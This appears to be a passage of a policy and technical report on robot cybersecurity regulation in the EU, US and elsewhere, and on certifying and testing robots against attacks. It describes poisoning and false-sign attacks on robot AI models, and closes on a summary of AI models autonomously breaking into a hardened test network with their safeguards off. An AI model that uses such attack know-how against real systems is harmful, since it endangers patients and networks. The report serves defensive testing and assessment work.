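| Machinery Regulation | An attack must not make the machine dangerous | 20 January 2027 | EN 50742, draft circulated in 2025 |
| AI Act | High-risk AI must resist attacks on its data and model | 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | CEN and CENELEC are responsible |

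The radio equipment rules apply to the robot because it uses Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and 5G. A device that connects to the internet must not harm the network, and if it handles personal data, it must protect that data. These duties already cover every unit that a manufacturer places on the EU market. A setup link that accepts commands from anyone, as in UniBLEed, is hard to reconcile with these duties. This suggests that having a rule in force doesn't guarantee that a product is secure.

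The Cyber Resilience Act covers almost any product that connects to a device or network, and will largely replace the radio rules' security requirements in December 2027. The hospital robot's manufacturer will have to sell it without known exploitable flaws and with secure default settings. The robot will also need protection against unauthorised access, a limited attack surface, and essential functions that stay available during an attack. The manufacturer will also have to keep a software bill of materials and supply free security updates for at least five years, unless buyers are likely to use the robot for less time.

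The Act counts cloud software as part of the product if the manufacturer designed it, or had it designed, and the robot needs it to perform one of its functions. Yarbo's and Pudu's cloud software failed to check which robots a user was allowed to control, and the Act would treat a flaw like that as a flaw in the product.

One part of the Act, the duty to report exploited flaws, already applies. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. Most known robot flaws don't trigger this duty because only researchers have demonstrated them.

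The Machinery Regulation deals with attacks that could hurt someone. Under its clause on "protection against corruption", connecting another device, directly or remotely, must not create a hazardous situation. The manufacturer must identify the software and data that safety depends on and protect them against accidental and deliberate changes. The robot must record interventions in that software, and a log of safety software versions must cover the five years after each upload.

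Control systems must also withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts" by third parties that could lead to a hazard. Manufacturers can therefore no longer argue under EU law that an attack falls outside foreseeable use, whereas ISO's draft on balancing robots leaves that question open. However, the Regulation would not cover stolen video or a robot that moves normally but delivers medicine to the wrong ward.

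EN 50742 is meant to supply the technical detail. CENELEC's 2025 draft lets manufacturers use either a self-contained set of measures or an approach based on IEC 62443. Following the standard will give manufacturers a presumption of conformity only after the European Commission has listed the finished version.

Of the four laws, only the AI Act names data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial inputs, and it requires protection against them only in "high-risk" systems. An AI model in a machine is high-risk if it is a safety component and the machine needs a third-party assessment under its own sector's law. If the hospital robot's manufacturer keeps the emergency stop and the detection of people outside the VLA model, as it should, the model may not count as high-risk, and the Act would then not require the manufacturer to defend it against poisoning.

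In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties for AI in regulated products by a year, from August 2027 to August 2028. For stand-alone systems in sensitive areas such as recruitment, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027. The compromise that Parliament and Council negotiators reached in May also removes machinery from the Act's direct scope and leaves the Commission to add AI requirements to the machinery rules. Robot makers may therefore have to wait for those requirements to learn how well their models must resist poisoned data sets or false signs.

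If defective software causes a robot to knock over a patient, the patient can separately claim compensation under the EU's new product liability rules. These rules cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and courts can consider a product's security when deciding whether it was defective.

### Rules in Britain, Australia and China

Legislators can also copy a voluntary standard into law. Since April 2024, Britain has required makers of connected consumer products to avoid shared default passwords, publish a contact for reporting security flaws and state how long they will supply security updates. All three duties come from ETSI's consumer baseline. Australia introduced similar rules in March 2026. Both countries wrote their rules for consumer goods, so they suit robot vacuums better than hospital robots.

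China's 2021 rules on flaws in network products are stricter for manufacturers such as Unitree, which must report a flaw to the industry ministry within two days of learning about it, whether or not anyone has exploited it. Researchers may not pass unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals, except the product's manufacturer. The rules help officials learn about flaws sooner, but a Chinese ministry may then know how to break into a robot before its foreign owners can protect it.

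### What the US put on its Covered List

Most electronic devices need authorisation from the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before anyone can import, market or sell them in the country. Equipment on the FCC's Covered List cannot get that authorisation, and on 28 July the FCC added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to the list. According to the FCC's *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026), a group of agencies convened by the White House had declared these robots an unacceptable risk the day before, and the law obliged the FCC to list them.

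Allen, Egan and colleagues, in *FCC Updates Covered List to Include Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices*, set out the definition. A machine must meet all four conditions:

- it can move, navigate or avoid obstacles on the ground;
- it works at a distance from a human operator, by following commands or responding to its sensors;
- it weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any docking station;
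- it has a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls functions such as movement or perception.

The software can run on the robot or elsewhere, so moving the hospital robot's model to an edge server doesn't change whether the definition covers the robot. The definition excludes drones, connected road vehicles, fixed industrial robots, and medical or surgical robots. None of these exclusions applies to a robot that carries trays, so a foreign-made one is on the list.

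"Foreign-produced" has a technical meaning borrowed from US government purchasing rules. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) explains that a robot escapes the label only if its manufacturer makes it in the United States and

cost of US components ÷ cost of all components > 65%.

The threshold rises to 75% in 2029. Suppose the hospital robot's components cost $20,000, including $13,500 for American components. Its domestic share is 67.5%, so the same robot counts as domestic in 2028 and foreign in 2029. Components from allied countries count as foreign, but foreign design does not disqualify a robot.

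Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* adds that the component test does not apply to "commercially available off-the-shelf" products. If many robots qualify for that exception, a company could assemble a robot in Ohio from Chinese motors, cameras and radios and stay off the list. Sidley doesn't mention the exception and treats the cost calculation as the main new burden, so manufacturers may need the FCC to clarify the exception.

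### Existing models and their updates

The restriction applies to new models. Shops can keep selling models the FCC has already authorised, and owners can keep using them. The restriction also does not affect federal government purchases, according to the FCC (2026). However, Cleary Gottlieb's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) notes that a House defence bill targets humanoid robots from "foreign adversaries".

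Sidley points out that the listing would have blocked even security patches for existing robots, because rules in force since December 2025 bar manufacturers from using the normal procedure to modify authorised equipment on the list. The FCC therefore suspended the ban for software and firmware updates on the day of the listing. Until at least 1 January 2029, FCC's *Waiver of Prohibitions on Certain Class I and Class II Permissive Changes* (2026) allows updates that fix flaws or keep robots working.

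US permission to update an authorised foreign robot may end long before a hospital retires it. If the manufacturer sells the same model in Europe in 2028, EU law will normally require five years of updates, while the US permission could run out after one year. The FCC seems likely to extend it, as it has similar permissions for drones and routers, but a hospital can't rely on that when signing a contract.

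The permission also doesn't cover hardware changes. A manufacturer that wanted to replace shared keys with a security chip in each robot would need separate approval, even though the change would fix one of the most common security failings in robots. The first such approval came in October. The law firm Wiley Rein's *Covered List Roundup* reports a waiver for hardware changes to an already authorised robot. This seems to be the one-year waiver described in Reuters' *FCC grants Intel waiver for foreign-made robotic devices* (2026), which the chip maker Intel received to avoid disrupting US semiconductor manufacturing.

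### How a foreign-made robot can win approval

The Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, can exempt a robot through a "conditional approval". Applications close on 1 January 2028. Allen and colleagues list what the manufacturer must disclose, including everyone who owns 5% or more of the company, every component and its country of origin, the source of the robot's software, and who is responsible for updating it. The manufacturer must also submit a timetable for moving production to the United States and report on it every quarter.

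The questions about software and updates directly concern security. But the listed disclosures don't include a penetration test, and K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) concludes that the process looks more like a manufacturing commitment than a purely technical security audit. Morrison Foerster considers approval highly unlikely for a company that relies heavily on Chinese suppliers, even if it promises to move production.

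The first robots approved were four models from Husqvarna, a Swedish maker of garden machinery. The FCC's *Conditional Approval and Exemption of Certain Routers and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) announced the exemption on 9 September and gave no end date.

### Does it matter where a robot was made?

The US government gives two reasons for the restriction. The economic reason is that dependence on foreign robots could leave the country short of them in a crisis. On security, the agencies warn that hostile actors could use robots' data to spy on Americans, or "remotely commandeer the robots". According to Sidley, their evidence includes a 2026 flaw that exposed camera feeds and maps from thousands of household robots. This appears to be the DJI vacuum case.

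The two approaches can give opposite results for the same machine.

| Robot | EU technical duties, once all apply | US Covered List |
|---|---|---|
| New German-made robot with strong security | Can be sold | Barred without approval |
| New US-made robot, mostly US components, one password for all units | Fails | Not barred |
| Unitree G1, authorised before 28 July | New units must meet the duties | Can still be sold |

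The US restriction in the last row does little about known flaws. *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that the FCC had already authorised Unitree's main products, including the G1, Go2 and B2. Researchers have hacked all three, but the ban applies to their successors, which might be more secure.

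Unitree told investors that new models could lose access to the US market, and that the FCC might later extend the ban to existing ones. The second concern has some basis, as FDD's *FCC Introduces New Bans on Chinese-Produced Equipment Linked to Cyber Risks* (2026) describes a move in June to stop imports of older, already authorised equipment from companies named on the list. Unitree is not one of those companies. The United States provided 13.3% of Unitree's revenue in its latest reported period, down from 19.5% in the previous one.

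Liu Gang, a Chinese economist whom Ma interviewed, says the restriction affects Unitree's market access, not its technology, and could make American robotics research slower and more expensive. China's commerce ministry says the measure discriminates against Chinese companies despite its neutral wording, and has threatened countermeasures. As worded, the measure would also cover a Japanese company's robot made in Germany. But Ma cites a Reuters report, based on four sources, that many non-Chinese suppliers are likely to receive exemptions, and the approval for Husqvarna is consistent with that report.

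Some American organisations support the ban. UC Today's *US Targets Chinese Humanoid Robots Over Hacking Fears* quotes AUVSI, a trade association for makers of uncrewed vehicles, which calls the threat "real and documented". Its American members could benefit from less foreign competition. CCIA (2026), which represents computer and communications companies, wants rules that "target identifiable threats". It estimates that the FCC's 2026 listings will cost $5.3 billion over five years, including the cost for products other than robots.

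A robot's country of origin is a poor guide to whether it has a missing login or a shared key. Researchers found basic access failings in products from both Ghost Robotics, which is American, and Mobile Industrial Robots, which is Danish. The strongest reason to consider origin is that technical tests can't establish whether a manufacturer can be trusted. Whoever holds the signing key for updates can change every robot in a fleet overnight, and testing today's software can't rule out a malicious update next year. A government with power over the manufacturer might be able to demand such an update. The G1's regular reports to servers in China and China's rule on reporting flaws give this concern some basis, although nobody has publicly shown that the Chinese government has used a Unitree robot this way.

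But where a robot is made is a poor measure of who controls it. A Chinese-owned company could in principle make robots in the United States from mostly American components, sign their updates in China and stay off the list. The US Commerce Department's rule on connected vehicles addresses control more directly because it depends on links to China or Russia, as Sidley explains. Robot manufacturers face similar questions only when they apply for conditional approval.

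Power inverters joined the Covered List on the same day, and their treatment suggests that industrial policy is at least part of the motive. In August the Department of War exempted inverters that qualify for a US manufacturing tax credit (FCC, 2026), although qualifying is not evidence that an inverter's software is secure. In *Tip of the Spear*, Goel, Inman and colleagues (2026) call the list a tool of "security-driven industrial policy" that is fast to use and hard to overturn in court.

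The EU's approach is more useful for securing the hospital robot because it requires the manufacturer to fix the failings that researchers keep finding. It is weaker against a manufacturer that is itself hostile or under pressure. A restriction based on who controls a robot's updates and data would cover that case better than one based on where it was assembled.

### Listed companies and the ITU draft

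Two of the five supporters of X.sg-eAI are linked to the Covered List, which has included ZTE's telecommunications equipment since March 2021 and the international services of China Unicom's US arm, China Unicom (Americas), since September 2022. The list also includes Huawei equipment, and services from the US arms of China Telecom and China Mobile. Editors from these three companies are writing the architecture document in Study Group 21's focus group.

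These entries restrict equipment and services, so an American manufacturer could follow a finished X.sg-eAI without breaking the FCC's rules. But it could not put a ZTE radio module in its robot. *Covered List Roundup* explains that since October 2025 the FCC has treated any product containing a radio module from a named company as covered, wherever the product was made.

The listings may discourage American companies from helping to write the draft or US agencies from citing it. If so, X.sg-eAI would lose reviewers from a country whose companies make many of the robots it is meant to cover. The listings are not evidence about the draft's quality, which reviewers can judge requirement by requirement.

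## How can a robot's security be tested and certified?

An assessor can check whether two robots share a password, but can only estimate how often a robot's AI model will follow a false sign. Several robot makers now hold security certificates, most of which cover access control, updates or the maker's working methods. The international and European standards these certificates are based on contain no test for attacks on a vision-language-action (VLA) model.

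### What can each kind of evidence settle?

In a conformity assessment, a manufacturer or an outside body shows that a product meets a standard or law. The table lists the main evidence an assessor can use for the hospital robot.

| Evidence | What the assessor does | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | Reads designs, parts lists and policies | Whether the manufacturer has published a support period | Whether the robot matches its documents |
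| Vulnerability scan | Compares software versions and open connections with lists of known flaws | Whether the robot has a listed flaw on that day | Flaws nobody has published |
| Penetration test | Tries to break in, within agreed limits | Whether a particular way in works | Ways in that the testers missed |
| Attack benchmark | Runs the AI model against a fixed set of attacks, usually in simulation | How two models compare on those attacks | Other attacks, and real cameras and motors |
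| Hardware trial | Attacks a complete robot and measures its movements | Whether the robot stops in time in the situation tested | Other places, loads and attackers |

A ban on shared passwords is easy to check. The assessor tries one robot's password on another and tries any default password in the manual. If any of these works, the product fails. The assessor also reads how the factory generates passwords, because testing two robots can't show that the rest have different passwords.

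An assessor cannot test a robot against every adversarial input, because the number of possible images, signs and sounds is practically unlimited. The assessor has to try a sample and estimate how the robot would respond to the rest.

A penetration test can prove that a robot has a flaw but not that it has none, because the testers may not have found a way in with the time they had. The two researchers who broke into Unitree's Go2 over the network spent seven days on it, and the robot might have passed a two-day test. A test report should therefore state how long the testers worked and what access they started with.

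### Testing the model and the machine

The assessor has to define a successful attack before testing the AI model. In *ANNIE*, Huang and colleagues criticize many studies for counting every malfunction as a safety problem, because a robot that stalls may endanger nobody. They grade violations as critical, dangerous or risky, and reserve "critical" for cases such as a knife too close to a person. A standard could use similar grades to set a stricter limit on attacks that injure a patient than on attacks that delay a delivery.

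*AttackVLA* counted failures that would have happened anyway as successful attacks. To avoid this error, Liu and colleagues recommend running every attack on the same set of tasks, all of which the robot can complete when it is not under attack. They also want tests of defences to measure how much each defence impairs the robot's normal work.

Liu and colleagues propose three levels of testing:

1. Standard simulators allow large numbers of trials that other laboratories can repeat.
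2. Tests with real sensors show whether an attack survives the step from a digital file to the physical world. For example, a tester might print an altered image and hold it in front of the robot's camera.
3. Trials on a complete robot show what the machine does as its own movements change what it sees.

For dangerous trials at the third level, they advise safety cages, soft targets, low speed and force, and an independent emergency stop. These precautions are sensible, but low speed can hide the danger of a delay in stopping. During a half-second delay, the hospital robot travels 15 centimetres at 0.3 metres per second and 75 centimetres at its normal speed. The laboratory should therefore repeat the stopping tests at full speed, with a soft dummy in place of the patient.

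### What do 300 failed attacks prove?

Suppose a laboratory attacks the hospital robot 300 times and every attack fails. The true success rate need not be zero, because a rare success might not have turned up yet. If each attack has the same chance *p* of succeeding, independently of the others, the probability that all *n* attacks fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

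(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

A quick approximation, when no attack succeeds, is 3/*n*.

| Attacks tried | Successes | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 13.9% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

Tightening the bound tenfold takes ten times as many trials. At two minutes each, 300 hardware trials take 10 hours and 3,000 take 100 hours. A laboratory could run the 3,000 trials in simulation, but the bound would then apply to the simulated robot.

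A 1% bound on an attack's success rate may still be too high, because attackers can try again. If a false sign has a 1% chance of fooling a robot on each independent pass, it has about an even chance of fooling it at least once in 69 passes. A delivery robot might pass the same sign that often in a week.

The trials also have to be independent. If the laboratory makes ten signs and shows each one 30 times, all the repeats of a sign may give the same result. In the worst case it has tested only ten attacks, and the upper bound is 26%.

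Most importantly, the bound applies only to attacks like those tested, on the same robot in similar conditions. A laboratory that tests 300 printed signs learns nothing about how the robot responds to false spoken instructions, or about a backdoor whose trigger the laboratory doesn't know.

A mathematical proof would be stronger evidence than testing a sample of cases. For some models, researchers can already prove that no change to the input below a certain size will alter the output. Liu and colleagues point out that such proofs traditionally cover one input and one prediction, whereas the danger from a robot depends on its whole path, because small errors can add up along the way.

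### Why does a good result go out of date?

Testing with a fixed set of attacks probably understates the risk from attackers who adapt, so testers should be free to examine the defences and adapt their attacks. Their attempts are then not independent, so the 300-trial formula doesn't apply. The laboratory can instead report how much effort the testers made, for example "no success in 200 hours, with full access to the model".

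A test result may also not hold in a new environment. A model that ignored false signs in a bright corridor might follow one in a dim basement or one written in another language.

Model updates are the most frequent cause of change. OpenAI tested two of its language models with a set of attempts to obtain forbidden hacking help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of them, and the newer GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%. This change was an improvement, but a robot maker that retrains a model to grip trays better could unknowingly make it worse at ignoring signs. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI repeated the attacks that had worked earlier and also ran new automated ones. A robot laboratory could do the same, keeping every successful attack to use on later versions.

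It would be wasteful to repeat every test after every change. A standard could match the tests to the change.

| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The model's weights, or how many actions it executes from each chunk | The full attack set, with a sample of hardware trials |
| A camera, arm or gripper | Hardware trials that use the new part |
| Other software, with the model's fingerprint unchanged | Tests of the patched interface, and stopping times |
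| The kind of site or task | Trials in the new setting |
| Nothing in the robot, but someone has published a new attack | Trials of that attack |

A manufacturer that updates its model every month could run 10 hours of hardware trials for each update, but probably not 100. It could update the model less often and release urgent security patches separately, so that the patches would need only the shorter tests.

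### Which robots have certificates, and for what?

KUKA (2026), a German maker of industrial robots, announced in July that it was the first robot manufacturer to obtain Security Level 2 certification under IEC 62443-4-2, the part of the industrial security series that covers components. The certificate covers its iiQKA.OS2 operating system with the KR C5 controller. If a factory added its own AI model to this controller, the controller would be certified but the system as a whole would not.

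Other certificates cover how a company develops its products. Universal Robots' *Cyber Security Management Certificate* shows that Teradyne Robotics meets IEC 62443-4-1, a standard for secure development. TÜV Rheinland's *Cyber Security Management*, a certificate under the same standard for a Mitsubishi Electric factory in Japan, applies only to the listed site and its departments, and records "Maturity Level 2". A buyer could easily confuse that with KUKA's Security Level 2, but a maturity level grades how well a company runs its development process, while a security level describes the attacker a product should withstand. A good process makes flaws less likely but doesn't show that a particular robot is free of them.

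The testing company SGS assessed a collaborative robot from the Chinese maker Dobot. According to SGS's *DOBOT’s CR 30H Series Achieves ISO 10218-1:2025 Cybersecurity Compliance* (2026), the robot met all of ISO 10218-1:2025's cybersecurity requirements in February. Those requirements are brief and rely heavily on the manufacturer's own risk assessment, so "full compliance" covers less than a buyer might assume.

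Robotics & Automation News (2025) reports that AiMOGA, part of the Chinese carmaker Chery, had its Mornine humanoid robot certified under EN 18031, the European standards for connected radio equipment. TÜV Rheinland did the assessment, which also covered machinery safety and radio performance. Certification under EN 18031 is close to what the hospital robot would need for its Wi-Fi and Bluetooth links, but the standards do not include tests with false signs or altered images.

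Some well-publicised certificates have little to do with whether a robot can withstand an attack. *Yaskawa America gets information security certification* (The Robot Report, 2026) describes an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, which concerns how the company protects information, including its customers'. China has had a state-backed scheme, China Robot (CR) certification, since 2016. *ABB 1st MNC to pursue, secure full CR portfolio certification in China* (Zheng, 2026) describes it as a safety and quality scheme and reports that ABB is the first multinational to certify its full product range under it.

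Buyers can also use comparative tests. Fraunhofer IPA (2026), a German research institute, offers an independent benchmark for humanoids that includes data security. Valve World Expo's *Humanoid robots A benchmark for industrial applications* describes the benchmark and mentions a vulnerability that was later repaired. It also gives 2028 as the expected date for ISO 25785-1, the safety standard for balancing robots, so no certificate can be based on the finished standard until then.

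Deciding how long a certificate should last is harder for robots than for products that rarely change. The database sec-certs lists a certificate under the EU's general cybersecurity scheme that covers version 1.2 of a ZTE network product from July 2026 to July 2031. A robot maker with monthly updates would release about 60 versions in that time. Unless the assessor extended the certificate to each update, the certificate would soon cover only software that no robot was running. A useful certificate for the hospital robot would list the model's fingerprint, the attacks tried, the number of trials and the assumed attacker.

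### The ITU's work on benchmarks and evaluation

ITU's Study Group 17 has finished one document on testing AI models and begun another. The group agreed the finished one, XSTR.AI-GSB, "Guidelines for security benchmark for foundation models", in June 2026 (ITU, 2026). Foundation models are large, general-purpose AI models, and many VLA models build on them. XSTR.AI-GSB is a technical report, so it can't require a robot maker to run a benchmark or reach a pass mark.

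At the same meeting, the group added X.seg-ai to its programme. This item is meant to provide security evaluation guidelines for AI in information and communication technology, and to become a Recommendation through the traditional approval process. It belongs to Question 16, as does X.sg-eAI, the draft on embodied AI. Neither title mentions robots or movement. X.sg-eAI could refer to X.seg-ai for general methods and add what a robot needs, such as limits on movement under attack and rules for hardware trials.

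Two other new items could help. X.tr-5gse concerns simulated 5G systems for security evaluation, which might let a laboratory test how the hospital robot responds to a bad link without disturbing a public network. XSTR.OCC-LLM will assess the ability of language models to carry out cyberattacks, which is directly relevant to deciding what attacker a test should assume.

### Which attacker should a test assume?

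Tests often classify attackers by skill, on the assumption that skilled people are rare and expensive. A December 2026 paper from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, weakens this assumption. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reports that two OpenAI models broke into a hardened simulated company network without human help, even though AISI had not planted a way in.

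The models' goal was to gain administrative control of the fictional company's research computers. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50. These results apply only to this network and these conditions, which Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes:

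- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking.
- The network had no active defenders. Automated protection ran on its computers, but no person or AI system responded to alarms.
- Some Windows protections were off, and the systems lacked the latest patches.
- A router error gave the models better access at the start than AISI had intended.
- The network was small, with no cloud services or real users.

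The absence of defenders matters because a security team might have noticed an intruder during 15 hours of work, though many organisations would not. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports on a US government team's test break-ins at two organisations, only one of which detected and contained the initial intrusion.

The network contained no robots, so the result doesn't show that GPT-6.2 Astra could take over a robot's motors. The result still matters to the hospital because the edge server and staff accounts that control its robots may be on an ordinary office network.

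IEC 62443 combines an attacker's means, resources, skills and motivation in a single scale. An attacker who rents an AI agent doesn't fit any one level, because they have sophisticated means but may have only $168 and general skills. KUKA's second announcement, *KUKA Becomes First to Achieve Security Level 2 Certification for Robotics Industry* (2026), says Security Level 2 protects against attackers with "limited resources and technical expertise". If such people can rent expertise, either Level 2 products must resist much better attacks or the level no longer describes what people with few resources can do.

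There are good reasons to keep the levels for now. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, and the public versions have safeguards. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but said that none of the weaknesses behind them were new. Basic requirements such as unique passwords and signed updates therefore remain worthwhile.

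Safeguards on the leading models offer only partial reassurance, since the NCSC attributes the falling cost of attacks largely to widely available hacking frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegal resellers. The software around a model can also matter as much as the model. In *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, Constantin (2026) reports that only Claude Mythos finished when the consulting firm set 18 models to break into a live network, but that cheap supporting software then closed the gap.

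Defining the attacker by access and budget seems better, because a laboratory can reproduce both. For the hospital robot, a test could assume an attacker who owns the same model of robot, can stand within Bluetooth range, has no valid account and can spend $1,000 on an AI agent. At the median cost in AISI's test, that would pay for nearly six runs. Because the attacker owns a robot, the testers should also have any information about its AI model that can be extracted from one.

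The laboratory can use AI agents itself, which would make long penetration tests cheaper. It would have to keep the agent on an isolated network and the robot behind a barrier with an independent stop. It would also have to revise the budget and the choice of agent often. AISI reported the first model to complete its attack on a small, weakly defended network in April 2026, and tested GPT-6.2 Astra on the hardened network only seven months later.
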